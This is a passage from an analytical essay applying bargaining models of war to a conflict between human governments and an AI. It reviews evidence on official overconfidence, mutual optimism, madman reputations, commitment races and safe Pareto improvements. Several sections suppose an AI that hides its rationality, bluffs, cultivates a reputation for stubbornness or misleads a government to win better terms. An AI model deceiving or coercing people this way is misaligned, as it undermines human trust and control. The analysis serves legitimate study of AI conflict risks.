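Suppose each error averages zero and has variance *s*², and the two errors have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the parties always make the same mistake. The variance of the disagreement between two human parties is then 2*s*²(1 − *r*). If a party that makes no error replaces one of them, only the other party's error remains, so the variance is *s*². Replacement therefore widens the typical disagreement whenever *r* is greater than one half.

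The next table gives the chance that no deal exists if errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation *s* of 0.15 and each side's costs are 0.1.

| Correlation between the two errors | Two human parties | One human party, one without error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 22% | 9% |
| 0 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 9% |

Barnett's missing premise holds in the upper rows of the table and fails in the last one. Two human states might be near the bottom if their officers read the same military history, hold the same theory of how new weapons will work and watch the same recent wars. They might be near the top if each relies on its own secret reports.

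The result shifts in Barnett's favour if, on top of these errors, each human party overrates its own side. If each does so by 0.05 and the correlation is 0.8, replacement barely changes the risk, which goes from about 15% to 16%. If each does so by 0.1, replacement cuts the risk from 50% to 25%, even though the rest of their errors are mostly shared.

The costs of war matter more than any of this. With costs of 0.02 on each side and no vanity, two human parties fail to reach a deal 43% of the time if their errors are independent and 34% of the time if the correlation is 0.8. If one party makes no errors, they fail 39% of the time. When the stakes are enormous relative to the costs of war, small errors are dangerous in every pairing, and replacing one human party with one that makes no errors changes little.

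An AI will also make errors. If its error is independent of the human one and has standard deviation *t*, replacing one human party with the AI reduces disagreement only if *t*² is smaller than *s*²(1 − 2*r*). When human errors are independent of each other, the AI only has to be more accurate than the human party it replaces. When their correlation is 0.4, *t* has to be below about 0.07, less than half of *s*. If the correlation is above 0.5, the replacement increases disagreement even if the AI makes no errors.

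### How overconfident officials are

The best evidence on the people who advise governments comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). The study covers 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, all attending one of four advanced military colleges. Each participant judged 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Participants made 63,130 judgments in total.

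A well-calibrated person is right about 90% of the time when 90% sure. Statements that these national security officials thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50%" to everything. They could tell which statements were more likely than others, but their overconfidence cancelled out the value of that knowledge. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Friedman found similar biases in students and financial professionals.

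These were quick answers to a survey, and governments often deliberate for longer. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. But he also argues that first impressions influence later judgments, and that leaders sometimes act on little more than first impressions. His example is the Bush administration's assumption that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after removing Saddam Hussein.

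Replacing one of these officials with a calibrated AI could cause a war rather than prevent one. Friedman's main result is that officials are too certain, which is different from having too much faith in their own side. Suppose two governments both think that A has a 90% chance of winning, when the true figure is 57%, as in the survey. Their estimates of their own chances add up to 1.0, so B gives in, and their shared overconfidence prevents a war. A calibrated B would put its own chance at 43%, the sum would be 1.33, and there would be no deal.

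Another of Friedman's experiments is more favourable to Barnett. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, apparently because people find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If two governments each asked their staff "Will we win?", the same habit would make the answers add up to 1.10 even if both staffs had the same evidence. That is within the limit of 1.2 that applies when war costs each side 0.1, but over the limit when the two sides' costs add up to less than 0.1. The habit may not be equally strong when people judge their own army, and patriotism could well make it stronger.

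Experiments with simulated crises address that question more directly. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) describe their earlier wargames, in which people played national leaders in a dispute over a computer network. Men overestimated their chances of success but women did not, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Players may simply have been trying to win a competitive game, so the researchers then asked 130 men, mostly students, to resolve three written crises as US president: a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. In each crisis, the men chose whether to make concessions, negotiate or use force, then rated how likely their choice was to succeed from 0 to 10. More confident men chose more aggressive options.

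The second experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. As Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, it measures confidence but can't show overconfidence, because nobody knows how the invented crises would have ended. The men also rated a policy they had already picked, so a preference for force may have made them confident, rather than confidence leading them to choose force. The wargames are more relevant because they compared players' expectations with their results. They suggest that at least some people overrate their own side, which is the error that a calibrated opponent can accommodate.

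Patty and Weber relied on evidence that groups usually reason better than their members, but *Fortune Favours the Bold* suggests that individual biases, if anything, grow worse in organisations and states. Friedman finds that the research is divided, and that groups are more likely to exaggerate a bias when their members already think alike. A war cabinet of loyal colleagues would be one such group.

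### Judging the strength of an AI

The analysis so far assumes that humans' errors stay the same size when an AI replaces their human opponent. Wei Dai expected them to grow, because people have no experience of fighting AIs. In the model above, if the remaining human party's typical error rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the risk that no deal exists is 21%, compared with 17% for two human parties with independent errors, even though the AI makes no error. The increase comes from the opponent's unfamiliarity, not its rationality, but an estimate of how likely war is has to include both effects.

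Goldstein gives more reasons to expect large errors:

- Researchers measure AI capabilities with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war.
- The fighting might be over data and control of the internet, where there are few past conflicts to learn from. Human rivals, by contrast, often use familiar weapons over territory they have fought for before.
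- Weapons may work very differently on the two sides. A biological weapon that could devastate a human population might do nothing to an AI.
- AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to say how much of an advantage that would be.

To these he adds the opacity of AI systems and their unpredictable behaviour in new conditions.

Goldstein recognises that this does not yet amount to disagreement. Both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict, and they could then agree on the odds and both be wrong. In terms of the model, his list is a reason to expect a larger *s*, but it has no bearing on *r*. He relies on further arguments for expecting disagreement. One is that AIs and humans may use quite different methods to analyse the same evidence, so their errors would have less in common than those of two human general staffs. Another is that each side may bluff, and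 that a bluff works better when nobody has a good estimate to check it against.

Goldstein also expects humans to overrate their own chances. Many people doubt that an AI could ever be a real agent, and they may go on thinking of AIs as tools or servants after this has stopped being true. A leader who thinks this way sees no opponent to bargain with and in effect puts the human chance of winning at 1. If the costs of war are 0.1 for each side, no deal then exists when the AI puts its own chance above 0.2. This is probably the most serious of Goldstein's worries for Barnett's argument, because human states rarely doubt that a rival state can fight back. But the doubt about AIs may not last. It would be harder to sustain among people who had watched AIs run companies or defeat human hackers, and an AI strong enough to rival a state would probably have done such things before any war.

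Goldstein proposes building AI systems that analyse information in a similar way to humans. The model supports this, because in it agreement about who would win prevents war. It also implies that an AI that has picked up human misconceptions from human writing might be a safer opponent than one that no longer has them, even though it would be less rational. Goldstein also recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, which avoids this trade-off because it brings the humans' estimate closer to the truth.

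A "more rational" AI would not necessarily be well calibrated. Friedman thinks officials are overconfident partly because they rarely find out how accurate their judgments are. Developers can test an AI on thousands of questions with known answers and adjust its confidence to match its accuracy. But no such answers exist for wars between humans and AIs, so an AI that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may still misjudge its chances in such a war. Competition could also reward overconfidence. *Fortune Favours the Bold* describes a simulation in which overconfidence has advantages in war, and Johnson and colleagues mention its possible value for morale and for bluffing opponents. In the first case in the table of beliefs, B's inflated estimate earned it more than half of the prize. Developers who select AI systems for their performance in contests might therefore produce an overconfident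 one.

A defender of Barnett can reply that a calibrated party can try to correct its opponent's mistakes by sharing its evidence, and that it may not need to share much. In the case where both states overrate A, a rational B only has to lower A's estimate from 0.8 to 0.7 for a deal to exist. Wei Dai's AI has a harder task, because it has to persuade humans who expect an even fight that they have about a one-in-five chance of winning.

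Friedman's results give this reply some support. A random group of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average error score was then 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had read nothing (lower is better). They improved almost entirely because they had become more cautious. Answering "50%" every time would still have scored better, at 0.250. The officials also got this information from their own colleges, which had no reason to mislead them. An AI that tells a government it is overconfident has an obvious motive to mislead, so the government would want proof that the AI may not be able to give.

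### Whether one optimist is enough

If humans knew that an AI was well calibrated, its willingness to fight would itself be evidence about who would win. The same reasoning explains why two rational players in Fey and Ramsay's dice game never bet against each other, whatever they roll. This reasoning challenges the historian Geoffrey Blainey's well-known argument that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this mutual optimism.

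The dice game can also test what happens when a rational player replaces a naive one. Suppose Alice and Bob are both naive and agree to play whenever they roll a 4, 5 or 6, without asking what the other's willingness to play implies. They then play a quarter of the time. If a rational Alice who knows how Bob decides replaces the naive one, she agrees to play only on a 6, because with a 5 she would be as likely to lose as to win against Bob's 4, 5 or 6, and would pay the fee as well. They then play one time in twelve. The replacement removes two-thirds of the "wars", as Barnett would expect, because neither player can be made to play.

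Even in games where either side can refuse to fight, peace depends on limits to how irrational the parties are. Fey and Ramsay allow leaders to ignore bad news, but not to rule out what is true. When leaders rule out the truth, both sides may choose to fight. A leader would make this mistake by being certain that an AI cannot fight back when it can. Fey and Ramsay also prove that any game between parties who process information badly is strategically equivalent to a game between fully rational parties with different starting beliefs. So an AI and a human government might both reason perfectly and still disagree as fallible parties do, if their starting beliefs differ enough.

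In most real disputes, one side can start a war without the other's consent. Slantchev and Tarar defended Blainey's explanation with their single-offer model, in which war happens if and only if both states are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that this result depends on using "optimistic" in two senses. The state that receives the offer is optimistic if it is likely to win the war, but the state that makes the offer is optimistic if it expects the other to accept. They prefer to define mutual optimism as the condition derived above, that the values the two sides place on war add up to more than the whole prize. On this definition, they argue, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational states to fight.

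They compare war to a light in an office that two students share. The light may be on when both are in, but either can switch it on alone, so the presence of both does not explain why it is on. Part of the dispute is about words, since neither pair of authors denies that private information can lead rational states to war. But it matters for Barnett's argument whether war needs two optimists. If it does, correcting either one prevents it, whereas correcting one may achieve nothing if the other's optimism is enough to cause war.

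Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, show that more information can even make things worse. In their model, a peaceful settlement gives each country half of the prize, and either country can reject it and start a war. If the countries are mutually optimistic in some situation but do not fight, and one of them then becomes fully informed, the result must be war.

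In one example, a country can attack with a new weapon (type A), only defend against it (type B), or do neither (type C). The types are equally likely, and each country knows only its own. A type B country wins 70% of its wars against type A and half of its wars against the others, so it expects to win about 57% of wars against an opponent of unknown type. War costs each country less than 0.067. If it costs 0.05, for example, a type B country would gain by fighting such an opponent.

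At first, two type B countries stay at peace. Each reasons that a type A opponent will attack anyway, so its own decision matters only against types B and C, where the odds are even and fighting is not worth the losses. If country 1 then learns both types, it no longer attacks when it is type A and its opponent is type B, because it would probably lose. A type B country 2 must therefore include this favourable case when deciding whether to attack. Its decision now matters against all three types, its average chance of winning is 57% again, and it attacks. War occurs in five of the nine combinations of types before country 1 becomes informed and in seven afterwards. It becomes more common because country 1's restraint when it would probably lose makes attacking country 1 more attractive.

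The comparison is close to replacement but not the same, because country 1 gains information and not better judgment. When both countries are type B, their estimates add up to about 1.07, which is below the limit of 1.10 with costs of 0.05 each. An informed country 1 would willingly give up slightly more than half of the prize to avoid the attack, but the fixed settlement doesn't allow it.

Private information about strength limits what bargaining can achieve. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) contrast it with private information about the costs of war. If everyone knows the balance of power, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and both sides will accept it whatever their costs. If the balance is uncertain, there may be no single division that both sides would accept whatever their strength. Strong parties then have to receive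 more than weak ones, which gives weak ones a reason to bluff, and no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. An AI that knew both sides' strength exactly could work out which division two informed parties would accept, but the humans would still have to decide whether to believe it.

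## Stubborn demands and reputations for irrationality

Two parties can agree completely about who would win a war and still fight if one of them makes the same aggressive demand regardless of the consequences. Game theorists call such a party a stubborn type, or sometimes a crazy type.

Suppose again that A and B are evenly matched and that war reduces each one's payoff by 0.10, so that each expects 0.40 from fighting. If both always demand 0.58, their demands total 1.16 and they fight every time. If a rational party that knows B's habit replaces A, it accepts the remaining 0.42, which is slightly better than war. The risk of war falls from 100% to zero, as Barnett would expect. But if B always demands 0.70, the risk stays at 100%, because the rational party would rather fight than take 0.30.

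The benefit also depends on A knowing that B is stubborn. If A is unsure and can make only one offer, it must choose between a safe offer and a gamble, just as it did when it could not tell a tough opponent from a weak one. With these numbers, a rational A gambles by offering B only 0.40 whenever it is less than 90% sure that B is stubborn, so it may accept a very high risk of war.

### The advantage of seeming irrational

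B benefits from being stubborn when its opponent recognises that it is. B gets 0.58, whereas two equally matched rational parties might have split the prize evenly. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that many attributes of rationality "are strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations". McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, traces the idea through the work of Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, another early nuclear strategist. Schelling's examples include mental patients who get their way because others believe their threats of suicide.

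Ellsberg described two ways in which a blackmailer could be convincingly mad. One is to be so unpredictable that the victim sees at least a 1% chance of the blackmailer doing anything, including going to war. That is enough to make the victim give in if war would be more than a hundred times as bad for the victim as giving in. The other is to have unusual preferences. Such a blackmailer calculates correctly but seems not to mind war, or to want nothing short of total victory. In the bargaining model, this is a rational party with very low costs of fighting or a very high value for the prize. Ellsberg later told McManus that he meant the theory as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice to its leaders.

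A rational party can also gain by pretending to be stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes what happens when two parties dividing a prize can both do this and delay leaves both worse off. Each party has some chance of actually being stubborn, in which case it demands a fixed share and accepts nothing less. A rational party begins by choosing a stubborn type to imitate. If the two demands are incompatible, each party waits for the other to give in, and whoever gives in reveals that it is rational.

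While both parties hold out, a rational party concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between holding out and conceding. The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. In equilibrium, both parties must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment, after which neither ever concedes. If one party would take longer to establish its stubbornness with certainty, it is weaker and must concede at the start with some probability.

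For example, suppose that the only stubborn type on either side demands 60%, that each party has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and that A discounts the future at 5% a year and B at 10%. In Abreu and Gul's equations, B concedes at once 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, a standoff begins that can last 23 years before each party is certain that the other will never yield. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as stubbornness becomes rare, but in this example it disappears slowly. Reducing each party's chance of being stubborn a hundredfold, to 0.01%, reduces the chance of a standoff only tenfold, to 1%.

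The same equations imply that if everyone knows B is rational, while A might be stubborn, B concedes at once and there is no standoff, but B gets only 0.40. If B is an AI facing a human government that might be stubborn, its known rationality keeps the peace to its own disadvantage. The AI would then have a motive to hide its rationality or find a way to make itself stubborn.

### How a small doubt can cause a war

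In Abreu and Gul's model, a rational party pretending to be stubborn can keep up the act for as long as it likes. But an opponent that can retaliate may force it to choose between a truce and ruin. Acharya and Grillo (2015) model that choice in *War with Crazy Types*.

Richard Nixon is an example of a leader who sought a reputation for irrationality. His chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, recalled Nixon explaining a "Madman Theory", in which he wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 Nixon ordered a secret operation in which 18 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew towards the Soviet Union.

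The simpler of their two games has at most three moves. A either keeps the peace or attacks. If A attacks, B surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A accepts an armistice or starts a total war.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| Armistice | 3 − *w* | *w* |
| Total war | 0 | 0 |

The number *w* is between 1 and 3 and is higher when B is stronger. If both parties are rational and each knows it, A never attacks. A would accept an armistice rather than fight a total war, so B would retaliate, and A would end up with less than the 2 it gets from peace.

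Now suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A is stubborn, meaning that A always attacks and always chooses total war if B retaliates. A rational A can then neither always keep the peace nor always attack. If a rational A never attacked, B would take any attack as proof that A was stubborn and would surrender, so a rational A would do better to attack. If a rational A always attacked, B would still be 99% sure after an attack that A was rational. B would therefore retaliate, so a rational A would do better to keep the peace.

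In equilibrium, therefore, a rational A attacks at random, just rarely enough that B, once attacked, does equally well by surrendering or retaliating. B gets a payoff of 1 if it surrenders. If it retaliates, it gets *w* if A is rational and 0 if not. The expected payoffs are equal when the probability that A is rational, given the attack, is 1/*w*. B in turn has to retaliate with probability 1/*w*, which gives a rational A an expected payoff of 2 from attacking, the same as from peace.

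Acharya and Grillo's example sets *w* at 1.1, so that B barely prefers an armistice to surrender. A rational A then attacks about 10% of the time. Adding the 1% chance of a stubborn A brings the total risk of attack to 11%. B retaliates against 91% of attacks, so the risk of war is about 10%, ten times the chance that A is stubborn. Both parties are rational in about 90% of these wars.

The size of the effect depends heavily on *w*. If *k* is the chance that A is stubborn, the equations give a risk of war of *k*/(*w* − 1), as long as *k* is small enough for B to retaliate at all. When *w* is 2, a 1% chance that A is stubborn produces a 1% risk of war, and rational parties fight only half of the wars. The tenfold increase therefore comes from a case in which retaliation gains B almost nothing, even against an opponent that backs down.

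The next table keeps *w* at 1.1 and varies the doubt.

| Chance that A is stubborn | How often a rational A attacks | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 53% | 50% |
| 9% | 99% | 90% |
| 10% | Always | 0%, because B surrenders |

Suppose an AI replaces a human A, and the rest of the world thinks the AI is less likely to be stubborn. If the perceived chance of stubbornness falls from 5% to 1%, the risk of war falls from 50% to 10%. But if it falls from 10% to 5%, the risk of war rises from zero to 50%, because B stops surrendering. B still benefits from this second change, despite the greater risk of war, because it no longer loses every dispute without a fight.

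In this game, the risk of war also depends heavily on whether A is actually stubborn, even if B's beliefs about A stay the same. If A is stubborn, it always attacks, and B's retaliation leads to total war 91% of the time. If A is rational but B still has the same 1% doubt about A, the risk of war falls to about 9%, and any war ends in an armistice.

### When each side doubts the other

In Acharya and Grillo's larger game, both parties can be stubborn. A again chooses between peace and attack. If A attacks, B offers A a share of the prize. If A rejects the offer, B either signs an armistice or starts a total war. A stubborn A always attacks and accepts only a generous offer. A stubborn B always makes a greedy offer and starts a total war if A rejects it.

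They set A's payoffs as follows:

- *z*<sub>A</sub> = 0.55 from peace
- *r*<sub>A</sub> = 0.555 from the generous offer
- *s*<sub>A</sub> = 0.45 from the greedy offer

An armistice is worth 0.545 to A and only 0.1 to B. The best that a rational A can hope for from an attack is that a rational B makes the generous offer, which gains A 0.005 over peace. If B is stubborn, A has to settle for the greedy offer, which loses it 0.10. A rational A therefore attacks only if it thinks the probability that B is rational is above

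(*z*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>)

which is about 0.95 with these values. Below that level, B's possible stubbornness deters a rational A completely.

If a party that is more clearly rational takes B's place, the paper's equations give these results, assuming a 99% chance that A is rational.

| Chance that B is rational | How often a rational A attacks | How often a rational B makes the generous offer |
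|---|---|---|
| 94% | Never | Always |
| 97% | 3% | 98% |
| 99.5% | 35% | 78% |

A is more likely to attack when B is more clearly rational. Most of these attacks end quickly because B makes an offer that A accepts, but they still do damage. When B is 99.5% likely to be rational, fighting continues to an armistice or a total war in only about 0.4% of disputes, though that is about seven times the rate when B is 94% likely to be rational.

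Acharya and Grillo explain such results with two motives. The **reputation motive** is A's wish to seem stubborn and so get a better settlement. It also limits how often a rational A can attack, because an attack sways B only if a fair share of attackers really are stubborn. If the probability that A is rational rises from 99% to 99.9% in the last row of the table, a rational A attacks about 3% of the time instead of 35%.

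The **defence motive** is B's need to make pretending unprofitable. A reputation for stubbornness deters attack, so a party that has one can be generous when an attack comes. A party that everyone believes to be rational has to deter attack through its actions, so it makes the generous offer less often. B's offers therefore become tougher further down the table, as its rationality becomes clearer.

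Pretending gains A nothing on average in any of these cases. A rational A gets 0.55 whether it attacks or not, while B's average payoff falls from about 0.55 in the first row to 0.51 in the last.

The effect of replacing a human with an AI therefore depends on whether the human is challenging or defending the status quo. If an AI replaces a human challenger and is plainly rational, there should be fewer attacks, at least once little doubt about its rationality remains. If an AI replaces a human defender, human challengers might attack more often, because they would expect it to give way. The same applies to humans who defend themselves against a rational AI. A government with some reputation for irrationality may be safer than one that delegates its bargaining to a system known to be rational.

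The exact thresholds carry over much less well. If the generous offer is 0.65 instead of 0.555, the level at which A starts to attack falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The model also requires each party to know what a stubborn opponent would demand and how likely stubbornness is, and to know that the other knows. Human states can base such estimates on each other's past behaviour. Humans and an AI might have no shared estimate, and an AI's fixed demands could come from a quirk of training that nobody had thought of. On the other hand, Acharya and Grillo chose assumptions that make war unlikely, because a rational party can stop the fighting at every stage and even a stubborn A will accept a deal that B prefers to an armistice, whereas real disputes may offer fewer chances to stop fighting or reach a deal.

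### Leaders with reputations for madness

The theory is thus divided on whether seeming irrational is an advantage. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first large statistical test, using news reports to measure how mad people thought each leader was. The test covers deterrence (whether other states start militarised disputes with a leader) and crisis bargaining (whether a state that a leader threatens or attacks responds with military action). McManus (2020) corrected an error in the paper's measure of relative military power, which changed the results somewhat. The figures below come from the corrected version.

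In McManus's deterrence test, which has 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness. A slight reputation made a leader about 1.4 times as likely to become a target, and the estimated effect of a strong reputation was about five times as large on the model's scale. The result held when McManus changed the measure, the sample and the controls. It contradicts Acharya and Grillo's prediction that possible stubbornness deters attack.

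Targets responded militarily in 42% of the 759 disputes in the crisis test, and did so more often against leaders with strong reputations for madness. A slight reputation for madness had no clear effect overall, but it made a military response less likely when the leader's state held less than about 40% of the two states' combined military capabilities.

One result does fit the idea that people give way to madmen. When leaders with a strong reputation for madness became the target of a dispute, they were less likely to respond with force. They may have had less need to, or they may have been less reckless than their reputations suggested.

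The evidence on strong reputations in crises is thin. Leaders with such a reputation started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, and the effect disappears if McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. The deterrence result rests on more cases, but Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence it most. The data also can't fully separate the effects of a reputation for madness from those of the behaviour that earned it. A leader who invades a neighbour may look mad and also give other states good reasons to act. McManus controls for the number of disputes each leader has recently started, but this only partly solves the problem.

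McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem. A threat works only if the victim believes the leader will carry it out after a refusal and hold back after a concession. A reputation for madness can make the threat more believable but also make the victim doubt that the leader will hold back. Consistent with this, a strong reputation did more harm in crises when the leader's state was more powerful, and so better able to make further demands. The deterrence data did not show the pattern this explanation predicts.

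McManus suggests in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* that leaders seen as mad should do best if others think they calculate rationally but hold extreme preferences about one issue. The example is Hitler during the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when opponents at first made the serious mistake of thinking that his extreme aims were limited to uniting German nationals. Conceding that one issue could therefore seem like a way to keep the peace. It would not seem so with a leader who appears extreme about everything or who seems not to weigh consequences at all.

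Experiments give the madman theory somewhat more support. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages over foreign adversaries but reduced their support at home. An AI has no voters, so it might avoid that loss, though it could lose human partners who had to live with the same behaviour. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary by the business school CEIBS of a talk by McManus on a later survey and experiment, reports that a reputation for madness makes threats more credible and commitments to peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong.

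Leaders also find such a reputation hard to manage. In *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, Chakraborty interviews McManus about Donald Trump's threats in the war against Iran. McManus thinks Nixon never acted madly enough for others to believe he was mad, and says the Soviets considered him their favourite American president to work with. She thinks Vladimir Putin's reputation faded when he did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) argue that the madman approach failed in the past and is unlikely to bring the United States better deals now.

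These findings concern human leaders, but an AI should face the same conflict between making its threats credible and making its promises credible. If humans think that an AI is unpredictable, they may fear its threats and still refuse its terms, because they cannot tell what it will do after they comply. A rational AI that understood this would want to seem immovable on one issue and reliable on everything else. Humans would probably doubt that the AI was really like this, particularly if they knew it had a reason to seem so.

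### Commitments that turn out to be incompatible

An AI may not have to rely on a reputation if it can credibly bind itself to a demand. It has then chosen to be stubborn, and its opponent has to treat it that way. A Center on Long-Term Risk model that Anthony DiGiovanni published in June 2026 describes how two such AIs, Alice and Bob, might end up in conflict.

Before they bargain, Alice and Bob can each commit to rules about how they will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. Each can also open or close channels through which they would learn about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing better ways to commit. Bargaining starts once both know exactly which procedure the other will follow. If they have committed to incompatible demands, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, each does whatever they planned to do if there was no agreement, which might be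 to fight.

The rules can be conditional. Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's procedure would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. In principle, this lets her adapt to Bob without breaking her commitments. But she has to choose her rules while unsure of his. If she waits to learn more and Bob knows that she is watching, he can commit first to a high demand and leave her to adjust. She may therefore stop observing his commitments, to show him that committing early will not influence her. If Bob reasons the same way, they both commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

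An example, which is not from DiGiovanni's model, shows how reasonable this can seem to each side. Suppose each party must commit to demanding either 0.58 or 0.42 of the prize before it knows the other's choice. If one makes the high demand and the other the low one, each gets what it demanded. If both make the low demand, they split the prize evenly. If both make the high demand, they fight and get 0.40 each. The high demand is then better for a party that thinks the other is less than 80% likely to make it. If each thinks that probability is 50%, both make the high demand and war is certain.

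Both parties have misjudged each other here. An equilibrium model would rule this out, because in equilibrium each party's expectations about the other are correct. DiGiovanni deliberately doesn't require correct expectations. That seems right for a first serious confrontation between humans and an AI, when neither would have much experience of how the other makes commitments. The danger is smaller when war is worse. If fighting leaves each party with 0.20 instead of 0.40, the high demand is the better choice for a party only if it thinks the other is less than about 27% likely to make the same demand.

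This weakens the simple case for replacement. A rational party gives way to a stubborn one only if it learns of the stubbornness before committing to its own demands. An AI that commits early and then meets a stubborn human government will fight it, as a second stubborn government would. Binding commitments help two rational parties keep a deal, but they can also remove the flexibility that lets one rational party avoid war with a stubborn one.

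One proposed remedy is a **safe Pareto improvement**, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the original bargaining would have turned out. They can adopt it without agreeing on what division is fair or who would have won. For instance, they could agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will renegotiate instead of fighting, and each will get 0.45 instead of 0.40. If the agreement doesn't change their demands, both gain whenever there would have been a war, and neither loses otherwise.

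In another version, an AI adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal added so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will threaten that goal instead of what it originally cared about. The surrogate goal is chosen so that carrying out the threat does less damage. DiGiovanni lists training an AI to have a surrogate goal among the commitments AIs might become able to make.

The weak point is the condition that demands stay the same. In the example, once a clash yields 0.45, the high demand is better whatever the other party does, since giving way yields only 0.42. Suppose each party used to make the high demand half of the time, independently of the other, and got 0.475 on average. If both now always make it, each gets 0.45, so both are worse off even though the agreement has prevented war. To avoid this, the parties have to choose their demands as though a clash still meant war, and each has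 to be able to check that the other has done so. DiGiovanni mentions software that would keep an AI's original demands separate from its rules for renegotiating, which could let AIs make this check.

Humans would find it harder to take part in such an agreement. A government cannot prove that it would have made the same demand without the agreement, and it may be unable to check the AI's side of the bargain. DiGiovanni's model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither party has private information, and it leaves out reputation because only two parties meet at a time. He does not expect imperfect credibility or private information to change the general case for safe Pareto improvements. But the assumptions of full credibility and no private information are the ones most likely to fail between humans and an AI, so the closest available substitute may be an ordinary treaty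 that sends incompatible claims to an arbitrator.

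## Anger, fairness and empathy

In the bargaining model, feelings such as anger and sympathy change the smallest share that a party will accept. Anger or a sense of injustice can make an offer feel worse than fighting, so a party may hold out for more than its strength justifies without deciding to be stubborn. Sympathy for the other side can make a party willing to accept less, because war feels worse than its material losses alone would make it.

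### How feelings move the bargaining range

Suppose again that A and B are evenly matched and that war reduces each one's payoff by 0.10. Each row below adds one feeling to that case.

| Feeling | What changes | A accepts at least | B grants at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Spite | The harm that war does to B is worth 0.08 to A | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Anger | Punishing B is worth 0.30 to A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
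| Fairness | B refuses to take less than half | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Empathy | The harm that war does to B costs A an extra 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Spite lowers A's felt cost of war from 0.10 to 0.02. A deal is still possible, but only if the two sides disagree about the odds by no more than 0.12, instead of 0.20. Anger also lowers A's felt cost, and in this example it leaves no deal that both sides would accept. But anger usually passes, so B may be able to avoid a war by waiting or by offering compensation.

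A demand for equal shares does little harm between equals but is more dangerous when one side is much stronger. If A's chance of winning is 0.8, A expects 0.70 from a war and B only 0.10. A would accept a deal that gave B up to 0.30, but B rejects anything under half as unfair, so they fight. Humans who insisted on equal terms with a much stronger AI would be in B's position.

Empathy widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and it matters most when war would hurt one side little and the other badly. Suppose A would lose only 0.02 from a war and B would lose 0.30. If A gives B's losses half the weight of its own, it treats war as a loss of 0.17.

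Even strong spite on one side need not prevent a deal, because a harsh settlement also hurts the other side. Suppose A subtracts *w* times B's payoff from its own. It then prefers a share *x* to war when

*x* > (0.4 + 0.6*w*) / (1 + *w*)

If *w* is 1.5, A needs a share above 0.52, and however large *w* becomes, the share it needs stays below the 0.60 that B would grant. But if B is equally spiteful, it also needs more than 0.52, and no division satisfies both. Replacing one state with a party that cares only about its own share would make peace possible, as Barnett would expect, but by changing what that side wants rather than how well it reasons.

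The public may have these feelings even when the leader is calm. *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war* (Lehmann, 2024) models a leader who can either buy off an enemy, such as a terrorist group, or hunt it down. The leader wants to be re-elected, and some voters feel strongly that the enemy deserves punishment. In this model, war can break out even when the peaceful solution is ten times cheaper. A government that let an AI handle its diplomacy would still face pressure from the same voters.

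### Why toughness can pay

Feelings that cause wars can also win better terms. In *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, Little and Zeitzoff (2017) start from a standard model of bargaining over resources, but allow parties to have attitudes to conflict that don't maximise the resources they get. Parties that gain more resources reproduce more, so successful attitudes spread. Little and Zeitzoff find that "irrationally" tough parties get better bargains but also fight wasteful conflicts more often. The biases that evolve match those psychologists have found in people, and inevitably lead to some conflict.

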